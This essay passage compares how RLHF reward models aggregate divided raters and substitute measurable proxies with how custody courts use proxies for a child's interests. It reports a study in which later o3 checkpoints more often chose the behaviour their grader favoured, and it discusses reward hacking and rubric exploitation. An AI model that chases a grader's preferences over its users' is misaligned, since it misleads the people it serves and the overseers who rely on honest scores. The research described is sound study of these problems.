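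Their survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. The proof that it works assumes that raters' choices change only gradually as answers change, so raters split almost evenly between near-copies. That assumption fails in this example, where all 100 raters prefer Plan 2 to Plan 3. Even if Plan 1 has half the total weight and the other two plans share the rest, Plan 2 stays ahead by 57.5% to 55%, counting a plan's comparison with itself as a tie.

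Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. That produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins. Plan 1 wins both of its contests, so it comes first. It would still come first if the minority had 49 raters, because majority labels don't record the minority's size.

The sixty could also make Plan 1 rank first by falsely claiming to prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, which would lower Plan 2's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

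A real reward model may not follow Borda exactly, because it computes all its scores from shared parameters and can't set each one independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models will, in certain cases, rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

### When averaging is defensible

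Raters make mistakes, and averaging is a good way to deal with them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result that supports averaging. Suppose the raters' scores for each option vary around that option's average, and that these deviations are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. Then the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their average scores, which is the ranking we would want if the deviations were errors.

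The 60/40 example breaks that condition because both scores depend on the same hidden weight. The raters who score Plan 1 above its average of 6.5 also score Plan 2 below its average of 7. Ranking by those averages would put Plan 2 first, as a rater with a w of 0.5 would, but no rater in the example holds that view.

Researchers disagree about which case real data resembles. Two papers from 2026 interpret the same two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in opposite ways. In MultiPref, several people compare the same two answers, and in HelpSteer2, several people rate the same answer from 0 to 4. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treats the disagreement as a matter of reliability, so it estimates a score for each rater and relies more on those with higher scores. The scores in MultiPref averaged 0.646, and the very low ones mostly belonged to people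 who had labelled too few items for their reliability to be assessed.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement among raters as structure, whereas the other paper treats it as unreliability. In MultiPref, raters favoured opposite answers in 46% of comparisons. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Such polarised ratings should be rare if people only made small errors around a shared opinion.

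But the HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness were just as polarised, at 24%. Correctness is much closer to a matter of fact than helpfulness is, so polarisation is weak evidence that a dispute is about values. By contrast, the MultiPref raters agreed completely on 87% of harmlessness comparisons, so the method of averaging hardly matters for most of them.

Removing bad raters is not a simple solution either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but they did not fall into a good group and a bad group, so there was no natural cutoff for removing raters.

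Choices that are hard to predict may still follow a pattern. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe differences in raters' tastes as noise in the training data. Their ten models at first scored below 0.74 at predicting people's choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they gave the models four features of each answer, such as its length and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84, so some of the apparent noise was a pattern the models had missed.

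Averaging makes most sense when raters share a goal and differ mainly in care or skill. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits one shared reward to raters who differ in how rationally they choose, and estimates how uncertain that reward is. For the two plans, the assumption of a shared reward is itself in dispute. If a developer judged reliability by agreement with other raters, the forty would look careless for holding a minority view, and the developer would give their choices even less weight.

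### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer, and how likely each score is, instead of a single score. The simplest version predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why this improves on the Bradley-Terry model, which can represent disagreement only by moving two answers' scores closer together.

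They also show that raters' choices alone don't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged. They fix this by collecting two more labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time, its mean is halfway between the bars and its standard deviation is half the distance between them.

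The developer could ask the divided raters those two questions. Fang and colleagues instead took the labels from existing reward models and LLM judges, so their estimates of human disagreement depend partly on how those models score answers. With labels from one of the judges, a model trained on MultiPref picked the better answer in 80.4% of pairs on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

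A developer whose reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer can be cautious and use a score near the bottom of that range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Raters had judged which answer was more helpful for half of the training data, and which was less harmful for the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. A model that predicted a range and used the bottom 1% of it preferred the harmful answer for 13%, and was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers.

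Caution worked in that test because refusing a harmful request is safe, but a custody dispute between fit parents has no such safe answer. The cautious choice may also depend on the shape the developer assumes for the distribution of scores. If each plan's scores are assumed to follow a bell curve, the bottom 1% falls at about 4.79 for Plan 1 and 4.72 for Plan 2, so the cautious choice is Plan 1. But no rater scored either plan that low. The lowest actual scores are 5.6 for Plan 1 and 6.2 for Plan 2, so a model that reproduced the two clusters of opinion would choose Plan 2.

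A diffusion reward model can represent such clusters. Wang and colleagues attached a small network to a language model that reads the prompt and the answer. The network starts from a random number and removes the noise in steps to reach a score. (In the main version, it produces 19 scores at once, for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence.) Running the network 32 times gives 32 different samples, which can form one cluster or several.

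They compared the samples with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

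The model also produced separate clusters more often when people disagreed more. It did so for 63% of the answers with polarised helpfulness ratings and 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. A developer who used the clusters to find contested questions would miss more than a third of the polarised answers and wrongly flag many on which raters largely agreed. Other methods have similar trouble. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual disagreement, with too many predictions in the middle of the range.

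When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot, they averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 attributes, and gave the chatbot only the resulting number, without the spread. The chatbot did somewhat better than two others trained with ordinary reward models, scoring 74.8 on the benchmark MT-Bench against 73.6 for the better of the two. This is evidence that the new model gives better average scores, but not that a chatbot benefits from learning about disagreement.

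They did use the spread to choose between finished answers, but subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Declining to decide the most uncertain 30% of cases helped more, raising accuracy on the remaining cases by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark. When uncertainty is high on a custody question, a chatbot could explain both plans without recommending either. However, these tests used items that already had an accepted answer.

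Separate distributions for each answer also don't show which scores came from the same raters. Suppose a model has learned the distribution of raters' scores for each plan perfectly but samples the two scores independently. Plan 1 comes out ahead only when its sample is 7.1 and Plan 2's is 6.2, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer Plan 1. To match that 60%, the model has to represent each group's two scores together.

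### Separate rewards for separate groups

*MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the raters belong to several hidden groups and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each, with group weights that depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), which is about judgements on humanitarian aid, similarly learns several sets of values that people can inspect. A gate weights each set using recorded facts about the context. For the two plans, one set might have a w of 0.7 and the other a w of 0.2. *AllotNet*'s validation used a synthetic population with planted values, so it could not show whether real raters form such groups.

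If the developer then combines the groups' scores into one, the weight given to each group determines which answer scores higher. The developer can read those weights and argue about them, which is an improvement on an ordinary reward model, but the chatbot still learns to give one answer.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a small set of separate reward models in which the share that scores one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters are. In the example, a model with a w of 0.7 that counts for 60% and one with a w of 0.2 that counts for 40% would match the vote.

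Weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would match the vote on these two plans equally well, because they also fall on either side of 4/7. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of weights can fit the same votes, and aim only to find one of them. A set that fits this vote may therefore misrepresent the raters' views about a third plan.

They also prove that a developer can drop extreme reward models with only a limited loss of accuracy. A model counts as extreme if it disagrees too often with a randomly chosen rater. If the cut-off is four times the lowest achievable rate of disagreement, a model that matches the forty is not extreme. A model that matches a group of fewer than 20 in 100 who always take the opposite side is extreme, and could be dropped whether the group's view is dangerous or just unusual.

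Halpern and colleagues train a separate chatbot for each reward model and suggest three ways to use them. The system can show several answers or combine them into one, follow the user's stated preference, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to its weight. For a parent with one decision to make, the first option gives the most useful information. A random pick would preserve the range of views across thousands of parents, but each parent would see only one view and might not know there were others.

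A developer can also choose the groups in advance and predict how their members would answer. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), language models that represent different communities work together with a main model. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that this relies on each community model representing its population well, which is hard to test. Its own method avoids that assumption by using survey-style data in which the distribution of people's values is known for every question. But someone still has to choose whom to survey, and matching a population's answers doesn't determine which answer a parent should follow.

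### Rewards that follow the user's values

A reward model can also take a person's values as an input, so that w is no longer hidden. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic scores shared by all raters and represents each rater by a set of weights on those scores. If the basic scores are stability and opportunity, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's w. Someone who prefers Plan 2 must have a w below 0.57. If they would switch to Plan 1 when the new school scored 7 for opportunity instead of 9, their w must be above 0.4.

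*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples of their choices, without retraining. It would be simpler to ask parents directly how much stability matters to them. They could then see the value the chatbot was using and correct it.

Fitting the reward to each user's values works well when the user is the only person affected. In a custody dispute, one parent may say that stability matters most and the other that opportunity does, and each has an obvious motive for saying so. The chatbot would then recommend a different plan to each parent, and both would arrive in court believing that an impartial adviser had agreed with them. A reward based on a parent's values also doesn't measure what is best for the child.

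*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. A reward conditioned on the user's values does so by giving each user a single answer. The developer could instead use the same conditioning to show how the recommendation changes with w. A parent who learned that Plan 2 is better only if stability gets a weight below 0.57 would know what the disagreement was about and could discuss it with the other parent.

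### Who chose the raters

All these methods take the pool of raters as given, but the sixty-forty split might have been reversed if someone else had recruited the raters. In the Pell Grant example, the raters were the company's customers. For the custody plans, they would probably be adults, although the decision is about a child.

Some of the raters may be AI models. About 240,000 of the 569,000 examples that Wang and colleagues used to train their main diffusion model came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by AI. A spread learned from such data may partly reflect the tendencies of the AI that produced the ratings.

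Using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied the raters' demographic mix and technical choices such as the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. Both affected how the trained model behaved.

The two can interact, as in the custody example. The table gives the share of raters who must hold the first group's view (w = 0.7) for Plan 1 to win when the rest have w = 0.2.

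| How the developer combines the ratings | Winner with 60 such raters | Share needed for Plan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters click on their favourite of two plans | Plan 1 | More than 50% |
| The same, with Plan 3 on the list | Plan 2 | More than 67% |
| Raters click with Bradley-Terry noise, two plans | Plan 2 | More than 67% |
| Developer averages the raters' scores | Plan 2 | More than 74% |

A developer who recruited 70 of these raters instead of 60 would get Plan 1 from every method except the last.

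## How a measurable stand-in replaces the value

The choice of raters and voting rule determines whose values a reward model learns only if the ratings reflect those values. Raters and judges cannot see what is good for a child, so they go by something they can see. A proxy is something measurable that a decider uses in place of the target, which here is what is good for the child. Proxy substitution occurs when a decision starts to track the proxy instead of the target.

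Suppose the target is how close a child is to each parent, and the proxy is whether the child runs to greet that parent. Proxy substitution can happen in three ways:

- The decider answers an easier question. A court's expert who cannot measure closeness notes that the child ran to the father, and treats this as settling the matter.
- The parties produce evidence for the proxy. A father who knows that the expert is coming promises the child a present.
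- Training optimizes the proxy. A reward model gives higher scores to answers that mention closeness, and the chatbot learns to mention it in every answer.

Only the father is trying to influence the result. The expert may be sincere, and the chatbot changes because the training program changes it. The remedies also differ. A judge can ask the expert to explain each step of their reasoning and look for evidence that the father could not have staged. A developer has to examine the trained chatbot's answers, because its scores will look excellent.

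### Valid facts that a court cannot verify

Scott and Emery take the idea of verifiability from scholars who study vague contracts. A fact is verifiable if an outsider, such as a court, can establish it reliably. A mother may know from years of living with a man that he ignores their child but be unable to prove it to a judge. Separately, a proxy is valid if using it would lead to better outcomes for children, assuming the court had the facts right.

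In a footnote, Scott and Emery give the example of a rule favouring the taller parent. Such a rule would be hard to manipulate, because anyone can measure the parents' heights, but it would be a bad proxy for the child's interests.

| Fact about a parent | Would knowing it help the child? | Can a court establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has been seriously violent | Yes | Sometimes, from police, medical or witness evidence |
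| Has turned the child against the other parent | In theory | Rarely |
| Is the taller of the two | No | Almost always |

More than half of American states presume that a violent parent should not have custody. Few people would object to that as a proxy, and it means the judge doesn't have to weigh violence against everything else. But violence at home often has no outside witness, so the judge may have only one parent's word against the other's. Studies that Scott and Emery cite found claims of domestic violence in 70–80% of disputed cases. The most careful study of abuse claims against fathers found support for about half of them in police records, medical reports, witnesses or expert testimony. The other half could still be true, since a real assault may leave no record.

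Scott and Emery think invented claims of violence are rare and exaggerated ones more common. A presumption that outweighs every other factor gives a parent with a weak claim a reason to raise it. They cite a finding by the law professor Margaret Brinig that mothers in Oregon made significantly more claims of violence after the state passed a law favouring joint custody. The increase fits their account, but it doesn't show how many of the extra claims were weak, because genuine victims who had kept quiet would also have had a new reason to speak.

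An invented example shows how the incentive could harm victims. Suppose 20 of 100 disputes involve serious violence, and all 20 victims report it. The judge believes 70% of these sound claims and 30% of weak ones, which are exaggerated or mistaken. With 10 weak claims, the judge accepts 14 sound claims and 3 weak ones, so 82% of the accepted claims are sound. If the presumption attracts 40 weak claims, the judge accepts 12 of them, and the sound share falls to 54%. A judge who notices this may become more sceptical and believe only half of the sound claims and 15% of the weak ones. The sound share then recovers to about 63%, but four more victims go unprotected. Scott and Emery expect both kinds of error, though they describe the growth of judicial scepticism as speculative.

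Parental alienation is the claim that one parent has turned the child against the other. No formal presumption supports it, but experienced evaluators in one survey ranked it second among custody factors, behind only a parent's active alcoholism. It became prominent in large part because of Richard Gardner, who described a "parental alienation syndrome" in the 1980s based on interviews with his own clients. He used no statistical analysis, and no later study has validated the syndrome.

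A child may reject a parent because of what the other parent says, because of how the rejected parent behaves, or just to escape a conflict of loyalties. Scott and Emery accept that alienation might be a good proxy in theory, but object that courts cannot verify it. They also report that scientists cannot predict whether the hostility will last, or whether taking the child away from the preferred parent does more harm than good. If scientists cannot predict these things, the proxy's validity is also unproven, and Scott and Emery's concession seems generous.

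Each of the two claims can also be used to rebut the other. A father accused of violence can present the accusation as proof that the mother is alienating the child. A mother accused of alienation can explain the child's hostility as fear of a violent father. Both sides can then use the child's behavior as evidence. In a survey of family lawyers and mental-health professionals, 35% of cases involved both claims.

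At least 32 states also tell judges to consider how much each parent supports the child's relationship with the other parent. Bill Howe, who chaired a task force on family law in Oregon, said such a provision would create good incentives: "You score points by explaining how you will encourage the relationship". But a lawyer can teach a parent to give that explanation, and a court can observe it much more easily than the years of encouragement that are supposed to follow.

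Scott and Emery would exclude evidence of alienation altogether and keep the presumption about violence, but only for claims with substantial corroboration, such as a medical report. They accept that this may exclude some genuine victims. In effect, the court would use recorded violence as a proxy for violence, giving up some validity to gain verifiability. (Their larger proposal, to divide a child's time according to each parent's past care, makes a similar trade.)

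### Experts who lend an appearance of science

Judges who cannot verify such claims often appoint a custody evaluator. The evaluator, usually a psychologist, interviews the family, watches each parent with the child, gives them tests and talks to people such as teachers. In a survey that Scott and Emery cite, 84% of judges wanted the evaluator to recommend a specific arrangement. Judges usually follow the recommendation.

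Scott and Emery repeat an example of how an evaluator might reach a custody recommendation. A child clings to the mother's leg. The evaluator concludes that the child fears separation from the mother, predicts that long separations will cause distress, and recommends that the child live with her and not stay overnight with the father for now. The observation may be accurate, but it covers only one moment of behaviour, and the court wanted to know where the child would do better over many years.

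Psychological tests make such conclusions look firmer. Scott and Emery write that the tests carry an "aura of scientific objectivity" while adding little to the interviews. Some, like the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, are valid for other purposes, but a personality profile is little help in deciding who should have custody. Others, like the Rorschach inkblot test, have little demonstrated validity for any purpose. In most American trials, a judge must check that expert evidence rests on reliable methods before admitting it, but few courts do this systematically in custody cases, partly because they chose the expert themselves.

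The main scientific review behind this criticism is Emery, Otto and O'Donohue's *A Critical Assessment of Child Custody Evaluations* (2005). It judged the tests designed for custody cases to be "completely inadequate on scientific grounds". It also questioned using well-established intelligence and personality tests, because they often have little to do with what the court must decide. The reviewers added in Scientific American's *Custody Disputed* (2005) that nobody had published a peer-reviewed study of the custody tests' effectiveness. An earlier paper by Otto, Edens and Barcus, *The Use of Psychological Testing in Child Custody Evaluations*, warned that some published tests did not meet basic professional standards.

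The lack of validation is especially serious in court cases, because evaluators have to detect small differences between parents and nobody has shown that their instruments can detect even large ones. In *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, an editorial published with the 2005 review, the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby points out that families with one clearly more suitable parent have usually reached an agreement in private, so the parents who go to court tend to be about equally good or equally bad.

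Gould and Posthuma (2016) defend child-custody evaluations in *The Unsubstantiated Claims of Turkat's Harmful Effects of Child-Custody Evaluations on Children*, a reply to a critic who had called such evaluations harmful. They concede that no empirical research shows which living arrangements are best for which children, but they say that a good evaluation gives the court information it would not otherwise have. The evaluator compares interviews with the parents, contact with the children, observation of parent and child together, records, and information from people who know the family, with psychological tests where appropriate. The evaluator can be more confident in a finding when more of these sources support it.

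Comparing sources does help with facts. Gould and Posthuma contrast a witness who calls a father loving with one who describes the daughter jumping into his arms and saying that she had missed him. I agree with them that the description is better evidence, because a judge can ask whether the scene happened. But five accurate descriptions would not settle the question of validity, which is whether such a scene shows that she should live with her father. The sources may also be less independent than they look because, as Gould and Posthuma acknowledge, a therapist or teacher has probably heard only one person's side.

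A later commentary, *Recognizing and avoiding bias to improve child custody evaluations*, also objects in its subtitle that convergent data are not sufficient. It reports a review of 50 evaluations that found selective use of data, arbitrary rulings on disputed facts and speculation presented as expert opinion. Those 50 may not be typical, but they show that collecting data from many sources doesn't prevent an evaluator from drawing unsupported conclusions.

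Gould and Posthuma also argue that about 90% of evaluations lead to a settlement, which spares the family a trial. That is a benefit of the evaluation if it caused the settlement. But about 90% of all custody disputes end in agreement, according to *Child Custody Evaluations*, a literature review for Maryland's courts (Babb, Danziger and colleagues, 2009). Evaluations may still help, because families who need one probably have harder disputes than most. However, a high settlement rate is not evidence of accuracy, because parents who expect the judge to follow the evaluator have good reason to settle on the evaluator's terms even if the recommendation is wrong.

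The profession has tried to raise its standards, but Martindale (2007), in *Reporter's Foreword to the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' Model Standards*, complained that many people involved in custody disputes had ignored repeated calls to do so. Babb and colleagues found that practitioners agreed on the components of an evaluation but not on how to carry them out. They recommended that Maryland allow only validated tests designed to assess parenting or the parent-child relationship. If Emery, Otto and O'Donohue were right about the custody tests, very few would qualify.

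### From factor lists to rubrics

A custody statute's list of factors and a developer's rubric both divide an unmeasurable value into parts that someone can judge. Katharine Bartlett complains that the statutory factors are open-ended, but a developer can avoid that problem by writing narrower criteria. For example, it is easier to check whether an answer "names the school the child would attend under each plan" than whether it "considers the child's needs." But an answer can name both schools and still give terrible advice, so the narrower criterion is a less valid measure of the advice's quality.

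A statute can also leave the weights to the judge, but a training program needs a number. Even when all criteria have equal weight, the result depends on how the developer divides the value into criteria. Suppose a rubric for the two custody plans has one criterion for stability and one for opportunity. The weight on stability, w, is then 0.5, and Plan 2 wins by 7 to 6.5. If the developer then replaces "stability" with two criteria, "same home" and "same school", and each plan gets its old stability score on both, the weight on stability rises to two thirds. Plan 1 now wins by 7 to about 6.3, which changes where the chatbot recommends that the child live.

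Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, used a rubric of this kind to measure and then train chatbots that talk to children. Their benchmark, KID-Bench, has 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying to self-harm. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- avoiding harmful, explicit or misleading content;
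- using language that suits the child's stage of development;
- giving emotional support without shaming the child;
- encouraging good choices and responsible help-seeking;
- setting boundaries, and directing the child to a safe adult when necessary.

The total is the plain average of the five scores. For questions set in a particular country, the judge added a sixth score for cultural fit.

The help-seeking and boundary criteria overlap, so an answer that tells a child to talk to a trusted adult can earn credit twice. This is usually good advice, but it is a proxy for keeping the child safe, and it can fail when a parent or other relative is causing the harm. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to questions where that might be the case. About 25% recommended a parent or family member without ruling out the person responsible, and only 31% explicitly recommended someone outside the family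 or not involved in the harm. A checker that only looked for the words "trusted adult" could have passed an answer that sent the child back to the abuser.

The rubric had better support than many custody tests. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology considered the criteria well grounded. But Arif and colleagues checked DeepSeek's scores against those of six other LLM judges, not against experts' scores. On 100 answers, they found rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.72. As with an evaluator's five sources, this agreement shows that the judges respond to similar things, but those may not be the things that keep children safe.

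### When the rubric becomes the reward

Arif and colleagues then trained a smaller model, KIDGuardLlama, to predict DeepSeek's scores. It gave the same score 80% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. They also had six models write answers, revised these using DeepSeek's criticism, and kept only those that DeepSeek gave full marks on every criterion. They trained a response model, KIDLlama, on about 22,000 of these answers. Finally, KIDGuardLlama scored KIDLlama's own answers, and those scores supplied the reward.

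By then, three proxies separated the child's safety from the reward. The rubric stood in for that safety, DeepSeek's scores stood in for a careful reading of the rubric, and KIDGuardLlama's scores stood in for DeepSeek's. KIDLlama could learn errors introduced at any of these steps.

On questions with no sign that a child was asking, KIDLlama averaged 4.92 out of 5, while the 13 models in the main test averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. It scored almost the same, 4.95, when the instructions gave the child's age, so it apparently answers everyone as if they were a child. That would suit a product only for children, but it would be a fault in a general chatbot, since an adult who asks a medical question may need the details that the rubric penalizes. The KID-Bench score cannot reveal this fault because the rubric scores every answer as a reply to a child.

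Because DeepSeek shaped both the training and the test, Arif and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may only reflect agreement with the judge. They therefore had three people compare KIDLlama's answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the strongest model in the main test, on 90 questions. Overall, the three preferred KIDLlama 60% of the time and Qwen 36%. The two reviewers with psychological training also preferred KIDLlama in blind comparisons. This is good evidence that training improved the answers as well as the score.

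The reviewers, however, wanted less "over-validation", clearer advice about what to do, and stronger guidance on when to involve someone else. A rubric that rewards emotional support would probably encourage somewhat too much of it, because each extra reassurance can raise the score and the criterion sets no limit. Arif and colleagues did not test whether the rubric caused the over-validation, which could also have come from the models that wrote the training answers.

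The cultural scores show a different gap. KIDLlama averaged 4.96 for answers set in Nigeria, close to the maximum. When three Nigerian annotators compared 50 of its answers with Qwen's, two preferred KIDLlama's about 60% of the time. The third preferred KIDLlama's only 6% of the time and called 64% of the pairs equal. The judge was applying rules about Nigerian culture that Arif and colleagues had compiled from public sources, so a near-perfect score meant that the answers followed those rules. It was little evidence of whether Nigerians would agree on the answers.

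Developers also write criteria to stop a model from exploiting other criteria. In the Kimi K2 work described earlier, Moonshot AI added rules against opening an answer with praise for the user and against explaining why the answer is good, because both can impress a judge without helping the reader. The company acknowledged that its rubrics might still favour confident-sounding answers to ambiguous questions, since they reward directness and discourage caveats. For the two custody plans, such a rubric could give a firm recommendation a higher score than an honest statement that the choice depends on how much stability matters.

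A chatbot could pick up such habits without knowing that a grader exists. It could also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader favors and producing it. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers favored another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader favored.

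This result comes from one training run, and the missing safety training makes it uncertain how far it applies to released chatbots. The method is still useful for contested values because it doesn't require a correct answer. A developer could teach a chatbot that its grader prefers Plan 1 and that parents want a neutral account of both plans. If the chatbot then recommended Plan 1, the developer would know that it was following the grader, even without knowing which plan was better for the child.

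### Reward hacking without a true reward

Reward hacking is the usual term for training that raises a score while making the behaviour worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines it precisely, using a true reward and a reference model, such as the chatbot before reinforcement learning. A score counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a model that earns less true reward than the reference model.

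The definition explains why a bad proxy can look good before training. The old chatbot's longer answers may be better on average because its short ones left things out. But a chatbot that learns to maximize length will write answers unlike any of those, and the correlation may not hold for them. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the reference model's behaviour guarantees a minimum true reward, and that this minimum can be higher when the correlation is stronger.

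All of this assumes that there is a true reward. Suppose the old chatbot recommends Plan 1 and Plan 2 equally often, and the proxy gives a higher score to plans that make fewer changes to the child's home and school. If the correct w is 0.7, Plan 1 is better and the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward across the two plans. If it is 0.4, Plan 2 is better and the correlation is perfectly negative. When both weights are defensible, we cannot tell from the definition whether training on this score would be reward hacking, or even whether the score is a proxy.

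The set of admissible weights suggests a replacement test, which is an inference from the definition and not something Laidlaw and colleagues propose. A proxy passes if optimizing it improves the outcome over the reference model under every admissible weighting. If the outcome gets worse under every admissible weighting, the training has resulted in reward hacking on anyone's values. If the outcome improves under some weightings and gets worse under others, the training has favored some of the disputed values over others.

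The admissible weights on stability again run from 0.4 to 0.7. The old chatbot's average total is 6.8 at a weight of 0.4 and 6.65 at 0.7. The table compares these totals with those that three proxies might produce. In the last row, the chatbot has learned to fill the child's week with activities, and its plans score 5 for stability and 6 for opportunity.

| What the score rewards | What the chatbot learns | Change at w = 0.4 | Change at w = 0.7 | Result |
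|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the piano teacher, where possible | To improve Plan 1 whenever it recommends it | +0.02 | +0.035 | Passes |
| Fewest changes of home and school | To recommend Plan 1 every time | −0.6 | +0.45 | Takes a side |
| Number of activities in the plan | To overload the child | −1.2 | −1.35 | Hacks the reward |

As with the plans themselves, the developer needs to check only the two ends of the range. With more than two goods, the developer would check the corners of the set of admissible weights.

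The presumption against a violent parent would pass easily if courts could always identify the violence, since no admissible weighting favours the dangerous home. If courts often get such claims wrong, it might not pass, because each mistaken finding moves a child away from an innocent parent. The developer or legislature therefore has to test the proxy as people will use it, including the errors they will make and the incentives it will create. The taller-parent rule would also fail, because if height has nothing to do with parenting, the rule does no better than a coin toss under any weighting.

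The test has three weaknesses. A wide enough range of admissible weights would make almost every proxy fail. Someone must also score stability and opportunity, which are hard to verify, so the test could end up comparing one proxy with another. Finally, because the test uses averages, a chatbot could pass by helping most families a little while seriously harming a few, so a developer should look separately at the cases where a mistake would be worst.

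A proxy that favours one side may also be the best one available. When two fit parents cannot agree, every fact about the child's life that a court can verify may favour either plan, depending on the weights used, and the judge still has to make an order.

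## When counting time cannot be avoided

A judge who decides custody has to settle where the child will sleep each night, because a child cannot be in two homes at once. However poorly hours measure what is good for a child, someone has to divide them. Courts also use time in two ways that are easier to avoid, so it helps to keep three uses apart:

- Division: the child spends nine nights of each fortnight with one parent and five with the other.
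- Evidence: one parent did most of the past care, so the judge infers that the child is closer to that parent.
- Trigger: once a parent has the child for 40% of the year, a different rule for child support applies.

A judge could look for evidence of closeness other than time, and a legislature could tie child support to what each parent spends, but neither can avoid dividing the child's week between the parents.

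### Dividing the week

Czech judges used to choose between care by one parent, alternating care and joint care. The Czech parliament's *Zákon č. 268/2025 Sb* (2025) abolished those categories from January 2026. The court now leaves the child in the care of both parents, without fixing either one's share, if they agree to this. Otherwise the judge sets the extent of each parent's care, taking the child's interest into account.

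Judges had already been moving away from sole custody. Ministry of Justice figures that Harašta and colleagues cite show mothers getting sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of cases in which both parents got custody rose from 5.2% to 27.4%.

The new law also gives the child a right to equal care from both parents. An official summary, the European Judicial Network's *Parental responsibility*, explains that this means equal involvement in the child's usual activities and does not require a 50/50 split of time. A judge may therefore order 50/50, 60/40 or 70/30. The judge has no formula for choosing, so the choice of ratio is no more settled than the choice of category, even though a ratio is more precise.

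A ratio also leaves out a lot that matters to a child. Five nights a fortnight could be a single block, with two moves between homes, or five separate nights, with ten moves. And some things can't be divided. The parents in the two custody plans could split the child's nights in any proportion, but the child can attend only one school, so someone still has to choose between the old school and the better one.

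In June 2026, the Czech Senate gave initial support to an amendment by 27 of its members that would require judges in custody cases to explicitly consider the child's safety and protection from violence (Šedová, 2026, *Senators want to strengthen protection of children in custody proceedings*).

### Past care as evidence

A judge who has to pick a ratio could divide the child's time in proportion to the care each parent gave before they separated. The law professor Elizabeth Scott proposed this in 1992 as the approximation rule. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, adopted a similar approach in its 2002 *Principles of the Law of Family Dissolution*.

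If parent A did 70% of the caretaking before the separation, the child would spend about 70% of the time with A. The older primary-caretaker rule would have given A custody whether A had done 55% of the caretaking or 95%.

The Institute's version has exceptions. Each parent gets a reasonable amount of time with the child, even one who did little of the daily care, and courts normally follow any agreement the parents reach. A court may also depart from the ratio to address domestic violence, to keep siblings together, to respect an older child's firm and reasonable wishes, or if the past division of care clearly doesn't match the child's attachments.

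Bartlett (2014) helped to draft the rule and defends it in *Prioritizing Past Caretaking in Child-Custody Decisionmaking*. Under the rule, judges look at past care instead of making the forecast that Mnookin doubted courts could make. A judge who counts past care has less room to apply personal views about good parenting, and the parents have less reason to hire experts to criticise each other. Bartlett also considers past care a "reasonable proxy" for the child's bonds with each parent, each parent's abilities and the child's need for continuity.

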